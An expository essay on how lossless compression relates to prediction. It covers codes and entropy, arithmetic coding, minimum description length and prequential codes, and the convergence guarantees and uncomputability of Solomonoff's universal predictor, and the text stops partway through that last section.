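# Does the best compression require a model of what produced the data? What Solomonoff induction and the Hutter Prize show about learning

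## Why compressing data and predicting it are the same task

Lossless data compression encodes data in fewer bits so that a decoder can restore the original exactly. Zip archives, PNG images and FLAC audio files use it. Its theory dates to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely data and long codes to unlikely data, so good compression requires good estimates of what is likely. Several researchers have since built theories of learning on that fact. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff suggested that the shortest program that prints a body of data could count as the data's ultimate model. In 1978, Jorma Rissanen began choosing between statistical models by the number of bits they save. In 2006, Marcus Hutter offered prize money for compressing an extract from Wikipedia, on the view that compression ratios can measure intelligence. Large language models, the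 systems behind chatbots, have revived the subject because developers train them by minimising a code length.

Many people in this tradition also infer that the best possible compressor must contain a model of the source, the process that produced the data, whether or not anyone knows what that process is. On this view, a program that compressed planetary observations as far as possible would have to contain something like the laws of motion, and a program that compressed English prose as far as possible would have to contain a good deal about English and perhaps about the world. Whether the inference holds depends on what a code length is and what it includes.

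### Codes and probabilities

A code gives every possible message its own string of bits, called a codeword. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a decoder can read a run of codewords without separators. For the symbols a, b and c, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, it would begin with the codeword for a, and the string 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca".

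There are few short codewords, only two of one bit and four of two bits, so a code that shortens some messages has to lengthen others. Grünwald shows in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that, for any code fixed in advance, fewer than one in 2^k strings of a given length can shrink by more than k bits. If the data come from a fair coin, the chance of saving more than 20 bits is therefore below one in a million.

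High probabilities are scarce in the same way as short codewords, because probabilities must add up to one. At most two outcomes can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most four can have 1/4 or more, and so on. The Kraft inequality makes this correspondence exact. In any prefix code, the sum of 2^−L(x) over all messages x is at most 1, where L(x) is the length of the codeword for x. Every prefix code therefore defines a probability distribution P(x) = 2^−L(x), though the total may fall short of one if the code leaves some possible codewords unused. Conversely, every distribution P defines a prefix code with lengths −log₂ P(x), rounded up to whole bits, so an outcome with a probability of 1/8 gets three bits. Theorists usually ignore the rounding and work with ideal lengths, which can include fractions of a bit.

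Take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The ideal length for a head is 0.15 bits and for a tail 3.32 bits, and since tails are rare the average comes to 0.469 bits per flip. This average is the entropy of the coin. In general the entropy of a distribution P is

H(P) = Σ P(x) · log₂(1/P(x)),

and Shannon proved that no prefix code can have a shorter average length on data drawn from P.

Anyone who designs the code for a different distribution Q uses more bits than that. As Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, set out, the average length becomes the cross-entropy, which equals H(P) plus a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q:

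KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

The divergence is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. If we use a code designed for a coin with 80% heads on the coin with 90% heads, it takes 0.522 bits per flip, 0.053 more than necessary. A code designed for a fair coin takes a full bit per flip, 0.531 more than necessary.

The codes described so far are for whole messages, while a predictor deals with one item at a time. Log loss connects the two. A predictor assigns a probability to each possible next item, and its log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the item that occurred. The log loss is near zero if that probability was close to 1, one bit if it was 1/2, and infinite if it was zero. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its items, each given the items before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the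 log losses over a sequence add up to −log₂ P(sequence), which is exactly the ideal code length of the sequence under P. A sequential predictor and a code for sequences can therefore describe the same distribution.

### From a predictor to a compressor

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns this identity into a working compressor. It gives the entire sequence a single codeword, so it doesn't have to round each item's code length up to a whole number of bits.

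The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces, one for each possible first item, with widths equal to the predictor's probabilities. It keeps the piece for the item that occurred. It then divides that piece in proportion to the predictor's probabilities for the second item, given the first, and again keeps the part that matches the data. After repeating this for every item, it has an interval whose width is the predicted probability of the whole sequence, and it sends just enough binary digits to identify a point inside that interval. A likely sequence leaves a wide interval, which takes few digits to locate.

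To encode head, head, tail from the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The first head narrows it to 0 to 0.9, and the second narrows it to 0 to 0.81. The tail takes the top tenth of what remains, from 0.729 to 0.81. Every binary fraction that begins 0.11000 lies between 0.75 and 0.78125, inside that interval, so the encoder sends 11000. The decoder, using the same predictor, writes a head because the number is below 0.9, another head because it is below 0.81, and a tail because it is above 0.729.

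The three log losses in the example add up to 3.63 bits, and the encoder sent five. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) shows that, in general, the codeword for a whole message is at most 2 bits longer than the ideal length, however long the message is. The average codeword length on data from P with a predictor Q is therefore at most H(P) + KL(P‖Q) + 2 bits. Real computers also work with limited precision, but *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that the resulting loss is negligible with ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

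Witten, Neal and Cleary (1987), who published a practical implementation of the method, listed as one of its advantages that it separates the model from the encoding, so an engineer can replace the predictor without changing the coder. The coder is already within 2 bits of the best that its predictor allows, so nearly all further progress has to come from the predictor. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) makes this point about language models. Developers train these models to minimise log loss on text, and a model with a lower loss on a given text will also compress it into fewer bits, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains.

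### From a compressor to a predictor

In principle, a compressor can also be used to predict. It assigns a length to every message, each length corresponds to a probability, and the probabilities of whole messages imply probabilities for the next item. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tried the most direct version of this with gzip, a common file compressor. They appended each possible next byte to the data so far, compressed the result, and gave each byte a probability that halves with every extra bit of output. If adding an "e" lengthens the file by 2 bits and adding a "q" lengthens it by 9, then "e" is 2^7, or 128, times as probable as "q".

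When Delétang and colleagues gave gzip the left half of each row of a photograph and had it generate the rest, its completions were much noisier than a large language model's. They also identified a bias in the procedure. Gzip saves space by referring back to earlier strings, but a test that adds only one byte of a string doesn't measure how well the whole string would compress.

Mazor and colleagues found a second defect. Suppose the true probabilities for the next bit are always 0.6 and 0.4. A compressor's output grows by whole bits, so the ratio between two predicted probabilities is always a power of two and can never equal the true ratio, 1.5. This small error recurs at every step, so the total excess loss grows in proportion to the sequence's length.

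Their own construction avoids this by working with complete messages. If the decoder reads a long string of random bits and decodes the first valid codeword, it outputs a particular message x with probability at least 2^−L(x), where L(x) is the length of the code for x in bits. The decoder therefore samples from a distribution whose log loss on x is at most L(x). Predicting the next item requires knowing what share of all the random strings leads to each possible continuation, and there are far too many strings to count one by one. But if the code is monotone, meaning that codewords come in the same alphabetical order as their messages, the strings that lead to a given continuation are all next to each other, and two quick searches find the ends of the block. The conversion is then efficient, and if the compressor comes within δ bits of the entropy on average, so does the predictor.

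Without the condition, the efficient conversion can fail completely. Mazor and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, there are data that a fast compressor can compress to exactly their entropy, yet on which every fast next-item predictor has an excess loss that grows at least in proportion to the length of the data. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. For example, each message could be a long string that a generator has computed from a short secret key, followed by the key itself. A compressor can send only the key, since the decoder can recompute the rest. A predictor that reads from left to right must predict the long string before it reaches the key, and if the generator is cryptographically strong, no fast method can distinguish that string from coin flips.

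The result is an equivalence, so if one-way functions did not exist, any efficient near-optimal compressor would yield an efficient predictor of nearly the same quality. (Strictly, the equivalence concerns a slightly weaker kind of one-way function, one that is hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths.) Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist. For everyday compressors, the gap between compression and prediction matters less than it may seem, because arithmetic coding is monotone and the strongest text compressors use it. These compressors already contain a next-item predictor, so nobody needs to extract one.

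### The shortest program

A single string has no entropy until someone chooses a distribution for it, but it does have a Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string and then halts. The program runs on a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run every program, and changing the machine shifts the complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string.

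The Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, a page about Hutter's prize, uses the digits of π as an example. To someone who sees no pattern in the first thousand digits after the decimal point, all ten numerals look equally likely at every position. That person needs 3.32 bits per digit, or 3,322 bits in all, and can only guess the next digit. Someone who recognises π can write a short program that computes the digits, including the next one, with certainty. Printing a million digits adds only the few bits needed to specify the larger number, whereas listing them literally takes more than three million bits.

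No computer program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose a program C could. A second program could then go through all strings in order of length, apply C to each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. Such a string must exist, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of up to a billion bits. The second program consists of C, a short loop and the number one billion, so if C takes up a few million bits, the whole program does too. But it prints a string that no program of a billion bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so C cannot exist. A larger C leads to the same contradiction, because raising the threshold to a trillion, for example, adds only a few bits to the second program.

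A computer can find upper limits on the length of the shortest program that prints a string. The length of any program that prints the string is such a limit, and running all short programs side by side can uncover shorter ones. But we can't generally be sure we have found the shortest, because a shorter program may still be running, and no general method can tell whether it will ever halt. Real compressors therefore look for particular kinds of regularity and miss others. Gzip looks for repeated strings, so the only pattern it finds in the digits of π is that the file contains just ten different characters.

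### How to count the bits of a model

The decoder in arithmetic coding needs the same predictor as the encoder, so the code length should include the bits needed to supply that predictor. Otherwise, a model could compress any file to zero bits by storing the file and giving it a probability of 1. There are several ways to count these bits.

A two-part code first describes a model and then uses the model to describe the data. Its length is L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model H, and L(D|H) is −log₂ of the probability that H gives to the data D. Rissanen's minimum description length principle is to choose the model that makes this sum smallest. One of Grünwald's examples is a table of the heights from which an object was dropped and the times it took to fall. One can list the table as it stands, or give the coefficients of the quadratic formula that follows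 from Newton's laws, the heights, and the small deviations of the measured times from the formula. The second description is much shorter if the table is long. A more elaborate formula would shrink the deviations further, but once it started to fit measurement errors, its extra coefficients would take more bits than they saved.

The principle does not specify how to encode the hypotheses. A hypothesis H may be short in one coding scheme and long in another, and with small samples the choice of scheme can determine which hypothesis is selected. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) nonetheless treats the model part, L(H), as the structural information in the data and the remainder as the random part, which only makes sense if the choice of scheme is constrained.

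A mixture code uses every candidate model instead of selecting one. It gives the models weights that add up to one and takes the weighted average of their probabilities as its own distribution. Because that average includes every model, the mixture's code length on any data exceeds that of a candidate H by at most −log₂ of H's weight. With nine equally weighted candidate coins, its code length is at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, more than the best coin's. A two-part code with the same weights always has exactly that overhead, so the mixture is never longer and is usually a little shorter. Grünwald attributes the waste in two-part codes to their reserving a separate codeword for the same data under every hypothesis. Solomonoff's universal predictor is a mixture over all programs that gives shorter ones more weight.

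A prequential code predicts each item from the earlier ones. The encoder and decoder start with the same untrained predictor and update it in the same way after each item. The encoder already has the data and the decoder has just decoded the item, so the trained model doesn't need to be sent. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) credits the idea to Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid, both in 1984, and describes the two-part code as the oldest construction in the family.

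For neural networks, the measured compression depends heavily on whether the model's parameters are counted. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia. The output was 8.9% of the original size, against 32.3% for gzip. When they added the parameters, at two bytes each, the total rose to 1,408.9%. A prequential code would include the short training program instead of the parameters, but the sender and the receiver would then both have to train the model, which takes a lot of computation.

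Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe a prequential code for an image classifier. A sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, both have the images, the network's design, its starting weights and the training procedure. Only Alice has the labels. She sends them in batches, encoding each batch with the network trained on the previous batches. After decoding the last batch, Bob can train on the full set and get the same final network as Alice. The message has therefore given him the information needed to specify the weights, even though every bit in it encodes a label. The regret is the number of extra bits this code uses compared with encoding the labels with the final network, if Bob already had that network. Yang and colleagues prove that for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the average regret is an upper bound on the description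 length of the trained weights.

### One coin, several codes

These methods agree closely on a small example, in which someone flips a coin 1,000 times and gets 900 heads and 100 tails. *2-State and Binomial Distributions* follows Wallace and Boulton's 1968 treatment of the same kind of problem, which was an early attempt to do statistics by counting bits.

If the decoder already has the coin's probability of heads, 90%, the ideal length is 900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.322, or about 469 bits. Otherwise, the encoder can send the number of heads and then their arrangement. The number can be anything from 0 to 1,000, so sending it takes log₂ 1,001, or 9.97 bits. Specifying how the 900 heads are arranged among the 1,000 flips takes another 464.42 bits, for a total of 474.4 bits.

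A mixture code can average over every possible bias θ from 0 to 1 with equal weight. The probability of the sequence is then the integral of θ^900 · (1 − θ)^100 over that range, which equals 900! · 100! / 1,001!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Minus the base-2 logarithm of this probability is again 474.4 bits.

A prequential code requires a rule for learning, and the simplest is Laplace's. After h heads in i flips, the rule gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(i + 2), as though one head and one tail had come up before the start. A head on the first flip has probability 1/2, and if it occurs, a head on the second has probability 2/3. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of the flips that occurred. Whatever the order of the flips, the numerators for the heads run from 1 to 900, those for the tails from 1 to 100, and the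 denominators from 2 to 1,001. The product is 900! · 100! / 1,001!, the same number as before.

The count-and-arrangement code also gives the sequence this probability, since 1/1,001 times one over the number of arrangements simplifies to the same fraction. The two ideal code lengths are exactly equal for any sequence of flips.

| Code for 1,000 flips with 900 heads | Ideal length in bits |
|---|---|
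| One bit per flip | 1,000 |
| Decoder assumes 80% heads | 522 |
| Decoder knows the true bias, 90% heads | 469.0 |
| Number of heads, then arrangement | 474.4 |
| Equal-weight average over all biases | 474.4 |
| Laplace's running count | 474.4 |
| Bias to the nearest thousandth, then the flips | 479.0 |

The cruder two-part code in the last row specifies the bias, then encodes the flips as if any number of heads were still possible. The specified bias already fixes that number at 900, so the code wastes about 4.6 bits on sequences that cannot occur. Using fewer, more widely spaced biases would recover part of the loss.

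The learning rule also affects the code length. A predictor that used the raw frequencies so far, without Laplace's imaginary head and tail, would give zero probability to the first tail after a run of heads, making its code infinitely long. Starting with half an imaginary head and half an imaginary tail gives a code of 474.3 bits here, slightly shorter than with Laplace's rule.

The extra 5.4 bits, 474.4 rather than 469, come from not knowing the bias in advance. This overhead grows slowly, as about half the logarithm of the number of flips, so a million flips in the same proportions would add about 10.4 bits to 469,000. With enough data, learning the parameter adds only a tiny fraction to the total length, so a prequential code can compress nearly as well as one that has the right model from the start.

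Of the three codes that tie at 474.4 bits, only the count-and-arrangement code includes an explicit parameter, the number of heads. The other two messages don't contain the number 900, but anyone could recover it by decoding them and counting. A short code length therefore doesn't show whether a message has a separate part that describes the coin. None of the three codes includes the reason the coin favours heads, such as its shape or the way the person threw it. The bias is enough for predicting more flips under the same conditions.

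### Three claims

Discussions of compression and intelligence often run together three claims that call for different kinds of evidence.

One claim is that better compression means better prediction. Hutter makes this claim on his Human Knowledge Compression Contest page, and Delétang and colleagues make it too. Mazor and colleagues accept it for monotone codes but prove, under the usual cryptographic assumption, that it does not hold in general for fast predictors.

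Another claim is that the best compressor contains a model of the source. Solomonoff identifies the ultimate model with the shortest program, which supports this view, and Hutter's page argues that maximal compression of an encyclopedia would require understanding its contents. Grünwald and Howard doubt the claim. Grünwald insists that using a code does not commit anyone to believing that the matching distribution produced the data, and Howard (1994) writes in *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression* that the probability model "need not describe the process that generates the data".

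The boldest claim is that if a trained neural network compresses data well, it contains a model of what produced the data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took this position in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that predicting the next word well enough means understanding the reality that produced it. Inferring understanding from short codes relies on Occam's razor, and Yang and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether that principle applies to networks with enough parameters to memorise their training data.

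## Solomonoff's universal predictor and what is proved about it

A mixture code does almost as well as the best model on its list, so its performance depends heavily on which models the list includes. Solomonoff's universal predictor is a mixture whose list includes every model that a computer could use. It is meant for induction in general, which means extrapolating any sequence of symbols without knowing its source. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, describe Kolmogorov complexity as an auxiliary concept that Solomonoff introduced while developing this predictor.

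In the original paper, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff proposed four versions of the method. He was not certain whether they were all equivalent, and he warned readers that there were few rigorous results. Most of the proofs came later, from Leonid Levin around 1970, Solomonoff in 1978, and Hutter and others since 2001.

### Random bits as programs

The definition uses a universal monotone machine, which reads its input and writes its output from left to right, never erases output, and can keep printing forever. If a fair coin toss determines each input bit, the universal probability of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

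Any particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. To avoid double counting, Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, includes a program only if removing its last bit would stop it from printing x.

Each extra bit in a program halves its weight. Suppose the data so far are 1,000 zeros, the shortest program for an endless run of zeros has 20 bits, and the shortest program for 1,000 zeros followed by a one has 32. The second program is longer because it has to specify where the run ends. If we ignore all other programs, the odds that the next bit is a zero are 2^12 to one, or 4,096 to one.

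Some programs print x and then stop, or keep computing without printing anything more. They contribute to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1), the values for x followed by a zero and by a one, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). The two would be equal if M were a probability measure. M is instead a semimeasure, which allows the sum to be smaller. Solomonoff corrected for the difference by rescaling, so that the probability of a one after x is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

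### A mixture of all the models a computer can approximate

Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous with a second definition, which replaces the random programs with a weighted average of models. The models are the lower-semicomputable semimeasures. They include the computable probability measures, distributions for which some program can calculate the probability of any string as accurately as we like. Levin also included models whose programs stall, because no program can list exactly the computable measures, since that would require determining in advance which programs will stall.

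A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate its values from below, producing estimates for each string that never decrease and that converge to the correct value. We may never know how close the current estimate is. M is an example. We can run all programs in parallel and, whenever we find another one whose output begins with x, add 2^−ℓ to a running total, where ℓ is the program's length. The total approaches M(x), but it may still grow because a program that has not yet printed x may do so later.

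The mixture is

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x),

where ν runs over all lower-semicomputable semimeasures. The usual weight w(ν) is 2^−K(ν), and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that approximates ν.

The two definitions agree because the opening bits of a universal machine's random input select another machine for it to imitate, and the remaining bits serve as that machine's input. The probability of selecting a machine halves for every bit in its description. Every lower-semicomputable semimeasure is the output distribution of some monotone machine running on coin flips, so selecting a machine at random amounts to selecting a model at random. For a given machine and the usual weights, M and ξ differ by at most a constant factor. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) sets out an exact correspondence in which each universal machine's M is a mixture with some computable set of weights,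 and each such mixture is the M of some universal machine.

Sterkenburg also points out that a mixture over the computable measures alone would be simpler and would converge on the same sources. The advantage of Levin's class is that it contains its own mixture, whereas a mixture of all computable measures is never computable.

### The proof for binary data

Solomonoff published the main theorem in 1978. This version follows Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. Let μ be the source's distribution, which the predictor doesn't know, and let K be the number of bits needed to describe μ to the machine. Let Q be the universal predictor after rescaling.

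The proof rests on a property called dominance. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, and one term of the mixture is μ with its weight 2^−K. Rescaling can only raise the probability of a string, so for every string x,

Q(x) ≥ 2^−K · μ(x).

The coin-flip definition gives the same inequality, except that K grows by a constant that depends on the machine. This follows because an arithmetic decoder that uses μ turns random bits into samples from μ. The first coin flips form a description of μ and such a decoder with probability about 2^−K, and if they do, the later flips make the machine print x with probability μ(x).

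Taking logarithms turns dominance into a statement about code length:

−log₂ Q(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K.

The universal code is at most K bits longer than the ideal code of someone who knows the source, however long the data are.

The excess for a whole string is the sum of the excesses for its bits. Let p be the true probability that the next bit is a one, given the data so far, and let q be the predictor's probability. The expected excess for that bit, given the same data, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence d between p and q. The expected values of d, added up over all steps, therefore come to at most K bits. Since d is never negative and this bound doesn't depend on the number of steps, it also holds for an endless sequence.

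The last step goes from divergence to squared error, using the inequality

2(p − q)² ≤ d · ln 2.

The factor ln 2, about 0.693, converts bits to natural logarithms. To check the inequality, hold p fixed and start with q equal to p, where both sides are zero. As q moves, the left side changes at the rate 4(q − p) and the right side at the rate (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, the right side always grows at least as fast as the left. Adding up the inequality over all steps gives the theorem:

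Σ E[(p − q)²] ≤ (ln 2)/2 · K,

where E is the average over the sequences that the source might produce.

Ignoring the machine constant, if a source takes 100 bits to describe, the universal code uses at most 100 extra bits and the total expected squared error is at most 34.7, even over an infinite sequence. An extra 100 bits would add only 0.02% to the code for a million flips of the 90%-heads coin. Vitányi concludes in *A General System for Machine Learning* that one universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions, though nobody can compute that distribution.

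### What the bound guarantees

A finite total means that the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones on almost every sequence the source could produce. It also limits the expected number of large errors. An error of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so with a 100-bit source we should expect at most 3,466 such errors, and at most 139 errors of more than 0.5.

The theorem doesn't fix when those errors happen. Poland and Hutter (2005) explain in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* that the squared errors need not fall steadily. The theorem therefore doesn't support Solomonoff's 2008 claim that the errors for individual bits must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the length of the data. Suppose the predictor is perfect except at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where the squared errors are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The total is finite, but at step 1,024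 the squared error is 1/100, far more than 1/1,024.

Solomonoff's example of a late burst of errors is a system that answers algebra questions until its mistakes are rare and is then asked about linguistics. A source that can answer both has a much longer description than one that knows only algebra, so K is larger and the limit on the total squared error allows new errors. For a source that takes a billion bits to describe, that limit is 347 million, which constrains very little until there are many hundreds of millions of bits of data.

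The guarantee is easier to picture when the source is deterministic, like a program that prints the binary digits of π. Such a source gives the correct next bit a probability of 1, so the predictor's extra code length is just its own log loss, which totals at most K bits. Suppose the predictor always guesses the bit to which it gives the higher probability. Each wrong guess means the correct bit had a probability of 1/2 or less, which adds at least one bit of log loss, so a sequence with a 100-bit program can cause at most 100 wrong guesses. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a related limit: the amounts by which the correct bit's probability falls short of 1 at each step add up to at most K · ln 2, or about 69 for this sequence.

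With noisy sources even a perfectly informed predictor makes mistakes, and Solomonoff's theorem alone doesn't settle how many more the universal predictor makes. Hutter noted that it would allow an informed predictor to make finitely many errors while the universal one made infinitely many. For predictors that guess each bit at random with the probabilities they assign, Hutter proved that the expected numbers of errors differ by less than

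H + √(2 · E · H),

where E is the informed predictor's expected number of errors and H is at most K · ln 2, again leaving out the machine constant. With a 100-bit source and a million unavoidable errors, the universal predictor makes at most about 11,800 more, an increase of 1.2%. Later work by Hutter extended the results to alphabets of any finite size and to other ways of scoring predictions.

The theorem assumes that μ is a computable probability measure and that the data never stop. It does not assume that the data points are independent or that the source behaves the same way over time. Poland and Hutter call computability a very weak condition and cite arguments that nature itself is computable. Sterkenburg considers it a real restriction and finds the claim that nature satisfies it hard to evaluate.

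The limit on code length holds without that assumption. Dominance applies to every string and every model on the list, so the universal code is at most K(ν) bits longer than the code based on any computable model ν, even if the data come from something no computer could simulate. But then the list may contain no good model of the data.

Sterkenburg points out that the proof only needs each model to have some positive weight. The bound on the extra bits needed to learn a source is minus the base-2 logarithm of its weight, so K appears in the theorem because we chose the weights 2^−K. Other positive weights would also give convergence for every source on the list, with different bounds. Sterkenburg concludes that the provable success comes from dominance, and that it is unclear what a preference for simplicity adds.

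### Predicting from the shortest description alone

Someone who accepts Occam's razor might prefer to keep only the shortest description of the data. A two-part code does this, and Poland and Hutter studied two ways to predict from one. A static predictor selects the best model for the data so far and uses its probabilities for the next symbol. A dynamic predictor adds each possible next symbol to the data in turn, finds the shortest description of each result, and compares the lengths. They describe much of machine learning as roughly static prediction, since engineers often train one neural network with a penalty for complexity and then use only that network.

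The dynamic and static predictors both converge if the true source is on the list, but their guarantees are far weaker than the mixture's. The mixture's total squared error is at most ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true source. The limit is 1/w + ln(1/w) for the dynamic predictor, after rescaling its probabilities to add up to one, and 21/w for the static predictor. Since w is 2^−K, these two limits grow exponentially with K, while the mixture's grows in proportion to K. The table gives the limits for the mixture and the dynamic predictor. It counts errors for zeros and ones separately, so the mixture's limits are twice those in the theorem above.

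| Bits needed to describe the source | Limit for the mixture | Limit for the dynamic predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 1,031 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 1,048,590 |
| 100 | 69.3 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

One of Poland and Hutter's examples shows that a better proof could not remove the exponential limit. Take 1,024 models with equal weights, so that each takes 10 bits to specify. One predicts ones forever. Each of the others predicts a different number of ones, from 0 to 1,022, and then zeros forever. Suppose the data are all ones. At each of the first 1,023 steps, exactly one surviving model predicts that the next bit is a zero, so the best description of the data plus the next bit is 10 bits long whether that bit is a zero or a one. The dynamic predictor therefore gives both a probability of 1/2 at each of these steps and uses 1,023 bits to encode a sequence that the mixture encodes in 10.

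The mixture does better than the dynamic predictor because its probabilities depend on how many models make each prediction. At the first step, 1,023 models predict a one and one model predicts a zero, so the mixture gives the zero a probability of 1/1,024. Over the whole run, its squared errors for the probability of a one add up to 0.64, compared with 256 for the dynamic predictor.

In *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2005) constructs a universal machine with the same problem. On this machine, one 64-bit program prints zeros forever, and almost every other 64-bit input prints some number of zeros followed by ones. Prediction by the shortest program then makes 2^64 − 2 errors on an all-zero sequence. The machine is otherwise ordinary, since any program for a standard machine will run on it with a 64-bit prefix.

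Noise causes a different failure, because program lengths are whole numbers. A predictor that compares the shortest programs for each continuation therefore cannot converge to probabilities such as 0.6 and 0.4, and one built from gzip has the same defect. Hutter disproved the conclusion of *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2000) that choosing the continuation with the shortest program is eventually as good as choosing the most probable one. On typical data the weight of the shortest program is within a constant factor of M, but a prediction is a ratio of two such weights, and a constant factor can change that ratio greatly.

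These are worst cases, and Hutter doesn't suggest that the method fails on sequences that occur in practice. Poland and Hutter also give a milder example, in which the candidates are a fair coin and N equally weighted coins whose chances of heads are 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on. The static predictor's total squared error is at least (N − 4)/84. For N = 10,000 that is 119, while the mixture's is at most 4.6. The total is large because many small errors add up. The error at step n falls roughly in proportion to 1/n for a very long time, which Poland and Hutter consider tolerable.

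### Accurate predictions without the true program

The theorem compares two sets of probabilities, p and q. The program that generates the data enters only through K, and the proof doesn't show that the predictor finds that program. Every program consistent with the data so far contributes to M, as *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* notes, so the universal predictor doesn't select a single program.

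Each new bit multiplies a model's weight by the probability the model gave to that bit, so data change the ratio of two models' weights only when their predictions differ. If the true source takes 100 bits to describe and a rival with identical predictions takes 90, the rival starts with 1,024 times the weight and keeps that advantage forever, without making the predictions any better or worse.

A two-part code selects a model, but it may never settle on one. In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, the true source produces independent bits that are ones with probabilities 3/4, 3/4, 15/16, 15/16 and so on, and a rival model gives 1/2, 7/8, 7/8, 31/32, 31/32 and so on. The true source has a 47% chance of producing only ones. If it does, the ratio of the rival's probability for the data to the true source's is 0.67 after one bit, then 0.78, 0.73, 0.75 and 0.74, and it keeps alternating above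 and below a limit. For suitable starting weights, the selected model therefore changes at every step forever. The predictions still converge, because the probability that the next bit is a one approaches 1 under both models.

Poland and Hutter prove that the selection does settle under stronger conditions, when the data points are independent in every model on the list and no possible outcome has a probability arbitrarily close to zero. For classification with independent examples drawn from the same distribution, they find that the method almost surely reaches the true distribution eventually, provided that distribution is on the list. Even then, the method identifies only a distribution, which many different programs could compute.

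The guarantee also covers only histories that the source can produce. If a source never emits two zeros in a row, the theorem puts no limit on the predictor's errors after two zeros, because that history has probability zero and adds nothing to the expected total error. Two predictors could both satisfy the theorem for this source and disagree completely about what would follow two zeros.

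## What the theory of universal prediction leaves unsettled

Solomonoff's predictor converges on every source that a computer can simulate, but no computer can calculate its predictions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had found the underlying reason in 1963, a year before Solomonoff published, while criticising Rudolf Carnap's programme to write down formal rules for learning from evidence, known as inductive logic. As Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument, Putnam required any such method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements.

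### A sequence that defeats any computable predictor

The proof starts with any computable predictor of binary data and builds a sequence that the predictor can't learn. At each step, the predictor runs on the sequence so far. If it gives a one a probability of more than 1/2, the next bit is a zero, and otherwise the next bit is a one. The sequence is computable, because a short loop around the predictor's own program prints it. Yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so its predictions never converge to the correct ones. Its log loss is at least one bit at every step, so a code based on it doesn't compress the sequence.

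Such a sequence can be as simple as alternating ones and zeros, which is what the recipe produces for Laplace's rule. The rule first gives a one a probability of 1/2, and the recipe writes a one. The probability of another one rises to 2/3, so the recipe writes a zero. That returns the probability to 1/2, and the recipe writes a one. The probability then rises to 3/5, so the recipe writes a zero, and the alternation continues. Laplace's rule needs 1,004.7 bits to encode the first 1,000 bits of this sequence. An engineer could add alternating patterns to the predictor's list of models, but the improved predictor would still be computable, so the recipe would produce a different sequence that it could not compress.

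The errors begin with the first bit, so the problem isn't limited to the distant future. But the recipe requires a source that simulates the predictor at every step and outputs the opposite of its prediction. An opponent in a game could do that with a copy of the predictor, but there is less reason to expect it of the weather.

### Predictions that are computable only in the limit

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) applies the recipe to M, the universal probability. If M were computable, the recipe would yield a computable sequence whose first t bits have a probability of at most 2^−t under M. But every computable sequence is one of the models in the mixture. If this one has a weight of 2^−100, for example, then by dominance M gives every opening stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2^−100. The two limits contradict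 each other from the 101st bit onwards, so M is not computable.

A program can still approximate M(x) from below with a running total. A prediction is harder to approximate because it is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and the running totals for both parts can grow. If the totals so far are 3/1,024 and 4/1,024, the estimated probability of a one is 75%. If a slow eight-bit program then prints x followed by a zero, it adds 4/1,024 to the second total only, and the estimate drops to 37.5%. Another slow program that prints x followed by a one could raise it again.

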